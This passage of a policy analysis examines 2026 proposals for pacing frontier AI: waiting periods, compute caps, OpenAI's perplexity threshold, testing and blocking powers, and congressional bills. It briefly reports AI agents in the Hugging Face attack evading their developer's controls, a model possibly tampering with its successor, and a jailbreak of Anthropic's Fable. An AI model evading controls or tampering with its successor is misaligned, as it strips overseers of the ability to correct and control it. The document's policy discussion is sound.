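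The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the period only when a company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that letting a powerful model build its successor is more dangerous than letting customers misuse it, so a company that does not trust a model with customers should not trust it with research. Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because companies stand to earn far more from superintelligence than from today's products. He cites an estimate in a leaked investment letter that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

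Patel's rule would let the public see what models the companies have. It would also reward companies for releasing models early, which is a risk when a model is dangerous mainly because of what outsiders could do with it. Patel thinks that if a released model causes no trouble, that is good evidence it is safe to use in research. AdamYedidia is less convinced, with some reason, because ordinary customers never give a model the chance to tamper with its successor.

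### Thresholds or a cap on computing power

Under Amodei's fifth principle, "pacing the frontier", regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values. The pace of capabilities growth would thus depend on how quickly safety research advanced.

Others would limit computing power instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log how it uses its chips and keep research on capabilities below a set share. In their example, pacing cuts that research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power and leaves 51 percent for serving customers, so the company could keep earning money from chips it had already bought. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error in the reported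 shares to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors could use the same logs to check that no company had broken a waiting period.

Lifland sees more promise in caps than Amodei does. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. An auditor can check compliance with a cap by counting hours of chip use, without having to decide whether a model is safe.

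Better algorithms would weaken a cap, however. A cut from 66 to 20 percent would leave researchers with about 30 percent of their former computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's policy example, the gains would make up for the cut in about 13 months. It would probably take somewhat longer, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. A lasting slowdown would still require the cap to keep falling.

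### OpenAI's limit relative to people

In their statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman say they want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if researchers solve alignment, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Amodei's plan has no such limit and would let a model of any ability go ahead once safety had caught up.

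The difficulty is choosing which people to compare AI with. An AI system may be far better than most adults at mathematics but worse than a good manager at running a project. OpenAI does not say whether it means an average person, a leading expert or a large institution whose staff use AI tools. If people with AI tools count, the limit would rise as those tools improve.

OpenAI's second principle, which requires sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, is closer to Amodei's fifth. The test for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to tell when a model reaches a threshold.

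### Perplexity as a threshold

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as if there were four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

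According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. OpenAI tests the models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data. The table converts the published scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
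|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He believes that most new abilities originate in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, and they cover only abilities that somebody thought to test. Developers can see from a falling loss that new abilities are likely before anyone knows what they are.

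He wants developers to agree not to exceed a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. One example is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. He did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

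Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the measure. Two of them make companies' scores hard to compare, because companies train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the token problem, but differences in training data would remain.

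Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator cannot tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can design a virus. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

The perplexity score also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, which is probably its most serious weakness as the basis for a limit. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between.

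Finally, no model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.6, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of what remained. Small reductions in loss near the minimum could therefore accompany very large jumps in ability, which is when a regulator most needs a clear signal.

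A binding limit would also give developers, who now want low scores, a reason to want high ones. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, get a high score on the test and teach the model to program later, so auditors would have to examine the training data as well as the score.

Perplexity still has an advantage over counting chips, because it falls when pretraining methods improve, even if the number of chips stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity is therefore useful as an alarm that prompts closer testing, but a fixed legal limit based on it alone would be easy to evade.

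### What each plan leaves open

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan measures | Days since training, and capabilities relative to safety | Perplexity and other evaluations, with monitorability first |
| Who decides | An agency, within a federal law | Developers would agree on standards, and society would decide how far AI may exceed people |
| Who enforces | The government | Not stated |
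| What is missing | The thresholds, and what counts as "significantly" more capable | The first limit, the people used for comparison, and what makes safeguards sufficient |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that only a law can ensure that every company complies. OpenAI says that shared standards should keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Without an enforcer, though, a careless company could ignore the standards, and competitors that set the limits themselves would also face the antitrust problem.

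People sometimes object that nobody can measure the frontier, but this is a much bigger problem for some proposals than for others. OpenAI's limit relative to people depends entirely on a good measure of intelligence, and Amodei's fifth principle largely does too. His waiting period requires only a rough judgement that a new model is significantly better than the last. A law could avoid even that judgement by applying the wait to every new frontier model, though this would delay some minor updates.

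### What other executives support

Musk's entire response to the September essay was "Dario is right". Altman's was more specific, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk mentioned no policy.

Hassabis also backed the essay, but Google did not visibly slow its releases. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei. Amodei's definition of pacing would allow such launches if the safeguards were adequate, so they do not show that Hassabis was insincere.

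Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* described the proposals from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as less detailed than Amodei's and less explicit about limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, objected to OpenAI's measure on the grounds that different laboratories' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Someone who favoured slowing down could share this objection.

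Supporters of pacing may want less of a slowdown than the word suggests. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' petition, said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". For example, if automated research would otherwise make progress ten times as fast as it is now, they might accept five times as fast.

### Whether pacing is too weak

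Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to about 50, though he believes the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the danger point. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and waiting 90 days for each would add up to about a year and a half. These totals overstate the delay if research continues on older models during the waits.

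Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowing down. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

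Under that plan, Chinese companies could catch up during the pause. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the negotiators would have to work quickly. But if Lifland is right about alignment, Amodei's plan would only delay the same danger by a few months. Someone unsure which of them is right has reason to support the waiting period now, because it delays dangerous capabilities at least a little and gives regulators practice. They also have reason to treat it as a poor substitute for an agreement with China.

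Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid arguments about how fast capabilities should grow, but officials would still have to decide which systems are too powerful for people to control. They would need much the same measurements as a regulator who set thresholds.

### Whether the proposals are marketing

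Amodei published his November essay 11 days after Anthropic became a public company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that warnings about dangerous AI advertise how powerful the product is, and that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic decides when a model advances the frontier and which work counts as safety research, so it also decides what its 14-day rule forbids.

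Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow down drew similar criticism. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" aimed at the coming share sale. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Mint acknowledged that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but found Anthropic's leaders sincere because they had worried about AI for years.

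But a law would not necessarily help the leader. Suppose two companies each need 60 days to build a generation and one is 60 days ahead. Without a required wait, the leader is a full generation ahead. If both must wait 60 days between generations, the same 60-day lead is only half a generation. The leader would lose even more if the law exempted companies that were only catching up.

The waiting period would therefore suit Anthropic best if it were behind OpenAI, and a hostile post reproduced by Freedom Bunker accused it of being behind. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which makes it harder to argue that he wants to burden small competitors. His motives also have little effect on whether a waiting period would work. They matter more for Anthropic's voluntary trial, where outsiders have to trust the company unless its embedded evaluators can see which models its researchers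 used, when, and for what.

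## Government power to test and block models

A waiting period is a legal limit only if an agency can enforce it, and no federal law yet gives any agency that power over AI models in general. Proposals range from requiring companies to publish information to letting officials stop a model's training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their positions on how much such regulation they want.

### Five powers, from disclosure to a halt

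Disclosure laws make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States* that California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027. Anthropic supported both, along with a similar law in Illinois.

Until 2026 Anthropic asked for little more than that. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. He thinks the least important requirements on a rigid list could easily take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work. For the same reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

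Disclosure now has the widest support of the five powers. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that the large developers and the safety advocates already back disclosure and outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sacks also accepts some disclosure.

In the June essay, Amodei argued that the government should go beyond transparency and require testing, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

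The Trump administration has kept testing voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported.

Licensed auditors could do the testing. Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. California has chosen private auditors. It recently passed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July and Altman has backed would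 be a hybrid of a government agency and a private organisation.

Private auditors have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing the next job to a competitor. A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Under that condition, a laboratory could not pay more for a favorable report, but an evaluator would still want to be hired again.

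The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. But it would need enough staff to keep up with every release.

The fourth power is control over release. Officials may be able to block a model, in which case a company can release it unless they object, or the company may have to wait for their approval. The difference matters most when the agency is slow. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act combines the two approaches. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company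 could release the model.

Amodei's June proposal would let the government block models, but only over the four dangers he identified and with protection against political favouritism. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. It may only ever have wanted licences for systems much stronger than today's, but its November 2026 statement does not mention licensing or specify who would check a company's safeguards.

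The last power is to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. In June Amodei thought the most powerful AI might soon need to be treated less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, but he advised against acting before the evidence justified it. By November he wanted mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as the speed limits already described. That month, experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this cap as a limit on the computing power a company may devote to having AI do AI research.

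A law's wording can leave large gaps in the government's power to stop a model. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it.

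| Company | Earlier position | Position in late 2026 | Should government be able to block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Disclosure laws only, until June 2026 | Mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits | Yes, including training, though its own draft bill was much narrower |
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models | Common standards and safeguards at each capability threshold | Names no enforcer |
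| Google | Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026 | Signed the voluntary White House accord | The proposed body would test models before release, under federal oversight |
| Meta | Promised in 2025 to stop development at its own critical threshold | Signed the accord; Zuckerberg rejects a slowdown | Supports voluntary measures |
| Microsoft | Backed the July letter in favour of open weights | Has made proposals with fewer explicit limits than Amodei's | No clear public commitment |
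| Nvidia | Organised the July letter | Signed the accord | Supports voluntary measures |
| SpaceX | Musk signed the 2023 letter, which wanted a government moratorium if companies would not pause | Musk signed the accord and suggested that rivals review each other's models | Supports voluntary measures |

A company's signature on the accord is weak evidence of what it would accept as law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures that does not rule out later regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren counts Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the chief executives who claim that the government should not impose meaningful regulations on their business, though she said this while attacking him.

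### Preemption and liability

A federal law can set a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling that stops them from going further. If Congress required a yearly audit and California also wanted the power to shut a model down, California would keep that power under a floor but could lose it under a ceiling. Disagreement over which to choose, known as the preemption debate, has delayed federal AI legislation more than any argument about testing.

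Technology companies first sought a federal override of state AI laws with no federal rules in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium. Later proposals paired an override with federal rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September 2026 that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

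Industry argues that dozens of different state laws cost money and slow the spread of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, under the group's own assumptions. If state laws do not slow adoption, about 94 percent of the estimated saving disappears.

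The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that count includes AI laws of all kinds. Tam lists only four states with rules on frontier safety, and a developer could deal with those by following the strictest one everywhere. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for businesses that use AI in many ordinary ways than for the few that build frontier models.

Anthropic has been on both sides of the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The draft bill it circulated in October would have overridden some state laws. About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety but would accept preemption on everyday matters such as content labelling and deepfakes.

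Liability raises a similar problem, because a company might argue that it cannot have been careless if it followed the law. Amodei thinks developers should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Victims would still have to prove carelessness, which strict liability would not require. After an attack by a swarm of agents, most of the evidence would be inside the company, so incident reports and outside audits would make such a lawsuit easier to win.

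### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

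The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would do more harm than the rest would do good.

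Companies covered by the FRONTIER Act would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. That version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could check whether a company followed its own plan but not whether it met a common standard.

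Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which puts the burden on the developer. Schiff uses the developers' own race argument to oppose voluntary rules, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

The SAFE AI Act is broader and less finished. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Transformer reports that the bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against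 third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any that have not passed by early January have to start again.

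California could move sooner. Its legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin reports that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on the November recommendations. The recommendations are not law, and companies could challenge any resulting law in court.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks has mocked the idea of a federal AI agency as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. The serious argument behind the joke is that AI models change within months, officials know less about them than the engineers do, and an agency that gets blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to delay. Amodei granted part of this in his June essay, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

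A deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill would limit the delay, but it would let a model through when the agency is overwhelmed. It also would not give officials better information. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who are not accelerationists, think nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a particular model will be. They fear that companies would keep taking the same risks with official approval, as Common Dreams reported.

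Accelerationists also object that compliance has fixed costs, which large companies bear more easily. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, to invent a figure, they would consume 40 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, 4 percent at $500 million, and 0.04 percent at $50 billion. On this view, the leading developers ask for regulation because they can afford it and their challengers cannot. If developers also shared a standards body and agreed on when to release models, the result would look like the cartel that Cohere's Aidan Gomez described.

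The charge would be well supported if the rules covered companies too small to build a dangerous model, or if the leading developers could choose the standards or the inspectors. It would also be stronger if a developer backed only rules that placed no burden on it. After a law took effect, the best evidence would be challengers leaving the market while the leaders carried on much as before.

#### Who the rules would cover

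The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The Kill Switch Act has a similar threshold of $100 million in computing, but the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Obernolte's co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act was aimed at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

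Few small companies could afford to reach those thresholds, so the fixed-cost argument is weak against these bills as written, though it may become stronger as computation gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $17 million after six years, and the law would begin to cover much smaller firms unless somebody raised the threshold.

A revenue test prevents that but creates a different gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. The exemption was meant to protect start-ups, but it would also have covered a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had nothing to sell. Such a company would have strong reason to rush, and it could have trained a frontier model without coming under the law.

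The small-company objection has more force against Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define an "AI company", so it might cover almost anyone. But the framework is unlikely to please the largest firms, because it would forbid them to own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.

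#### Who would write and apply them

The capture argument is stronger when applied to the choice of inspectors. Industry would fund Hassabis's standards body, and Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators. Sacks doubts that METR is independent enough of Anthropic. Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce this dependence on industry, though officials who hope to work for a laboratory may also be lenient with it.

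Amodei's November principles do not fit the charge especially well. Anthropic already does some of what he would require of others, such as admitting embedded evaluators, so that part would add little burden. But the waiting period he wants in law is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out, so the law would restrict the company more than its own rule does.

The October draft is harder to defend. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did evade their controls, but the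 known harm was far below both thresholds, so officials could not have blocked the model under the draft even if they had foreseen exactly that attack.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals the company had advocated since June. But in June Amodei had written of blocking models that present "unacceptable risks", without requiring that the harm be imminent. An imminence test suits a model that could help a terrorist tomorrow, but not automated AI research, where the danger builds up over several generations. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already is.

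The draft would have protected all frontier developers, including Anthropic's rivals, from a strong regulator. If that is evidence of regulatory capture, it is a different kind from the one Sacks alleges, in which Anthropic seeks heavy rules that burden its rivals. Bullock, who works at the policy institute LawAI, concludes more harshly that Anthropic wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. A simpler explanation is that a company with commercial interests asked for a bill it could accept. Anthropic's response to the SAFE AI Act could test these explanations, because the act provides for evaluators inside companies and limits on speed, both of which Amodei says he wants.

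### The release orders of June 2026

The federal government blocked frontier models in 2026 without any of these laws. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing, it used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the controls required Anthropic to suspend use by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers in response.

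Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted because a partner, which Gold identified as Amazon, had found what it said was a jailbreak that gave Fable Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. Both claims could be true. A common type of jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that is unusually good at hacking, so similar weaknesses in other models were not by themselves a reason to leave Fable available.

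On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. An informal review of later releases, which Congress had never voted on, therefore remained after the order ended.

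The White House asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied and postponed the full launch, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", since a business left off the list could lose out to a competitor on it and have no rule to appeal to. He did not oppose the testing.

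Officials reached a decision and reversed it in less than three weeks, which weakens the accelerationist objection that government review is slow. But the episode strengthens the objection that such review is unpredictable, because the government published no standard that a model had to meet and did not disclose the risks that it and Anthropic had worked on. Without that information, a company cannot tell what will get its next model blocked, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating two companies alike. A statute that named the risks, required an outside assessment and gave companies a right of appeal would give the government a clearer power than the one it used in June, and in some respects a narrower one.

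### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, the government had pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. The company refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still angry about the dispute in late July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

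The Pentagon's side has a good democratic argument. Voters elect the government, not Amodei, and if a supplier can decide which lawful missions its product may serve, it has a veto over defence policy. Soldiers also cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw. But the case should make accelerationists who fear central control uncomfortable, because the state was demanding fewer restrictions on its own use of AI.

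Anthropic's best reply is that the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. In his June essay, Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI could use that data to infer private facts about every citizen, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out mass surveillance. He wants legislation to prevent this. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but would ban their use at home and give courts or a legal review panel the power to switch them off.

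A company that refuses to sell would normally lose the contract, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. The designation went further by labeling the company itself a danger. This matters for any power to block models, because an official who can hold back a product for safety reasons can also threaten to do so for other reasons. There is no evidence that the June export order was punishment for the dispute, and the government lifted it quickly. But if the order had been punishment, Anthropic would have had trouble proving it.

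Amodei's demand for protection against political favouritism therefore goes beyond a company's usual wish for a lenient regulator. It also gives a reason to care which agency reviews models. The three main bills would assign the review to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order but does not run the armed forces. Gottheimer's bill would assign it to the NSA, which has the technical skill and security clearances but is part of the Defense Department.

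## The claimed right to build and share AI

A government that blocks a model stops people from building, selling or sharing it, which opponents of limits often call a violation of rights. They tend to combine four claims: that people have a property right to use computers, that publishing code and model weights is free speech, that small firms have a right to enter the market, and that the public benefits when power over AI is widely spread. These claims protect different people. A right to publish weights does not help OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their best models' weights secret, and a right to run a computer does not include a right to run somebody else's model on it.

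### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The property claim rests on computers being general-purpose tools. People use them to write, trade and do research, so a government that rations computing can restrict almost anything people do. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, adds that heavy compliance burdens can amount to a ban even when legislators did not intend one.

Montana put the claim into law on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that lawyers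 call this test strict scrutiny, the toughest that American courts apply. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, supports the test because it moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

Suppose Montana banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A court would have to decide:

1. whether the ban restricts the private use of computers for a lawful purpose;
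2. whether the state is protecting the public from something serious enough to count as compelling;
3. whether a milder measure, such as safety testing or liability, would do the same job.

The ban would probably fail at the last step. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling aim, but the state would have to show that it needed a ban even though no disaster had happened and experts disagreed about the danger. It could much more easily defend an order against one model that had already helped testers design a pathogen. The Act's four examples of compelling interests include action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, but not catastrophic risk from AI. The list is not exhaustive.

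The Act's special provision for critical infrastructure creates a duty, not an exemption. If an AI system helps to control such a facility and makes or strongly influences consequential decisions, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy, but may do so after the system is running. An earlier draft before the Montana Legislature would have required operators to be able to disable the AI, but legislators dropped that requirement. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) still lists a shutdown mechanism and a yearly risk review among the Act's requirements, but the enacted text contains neither.

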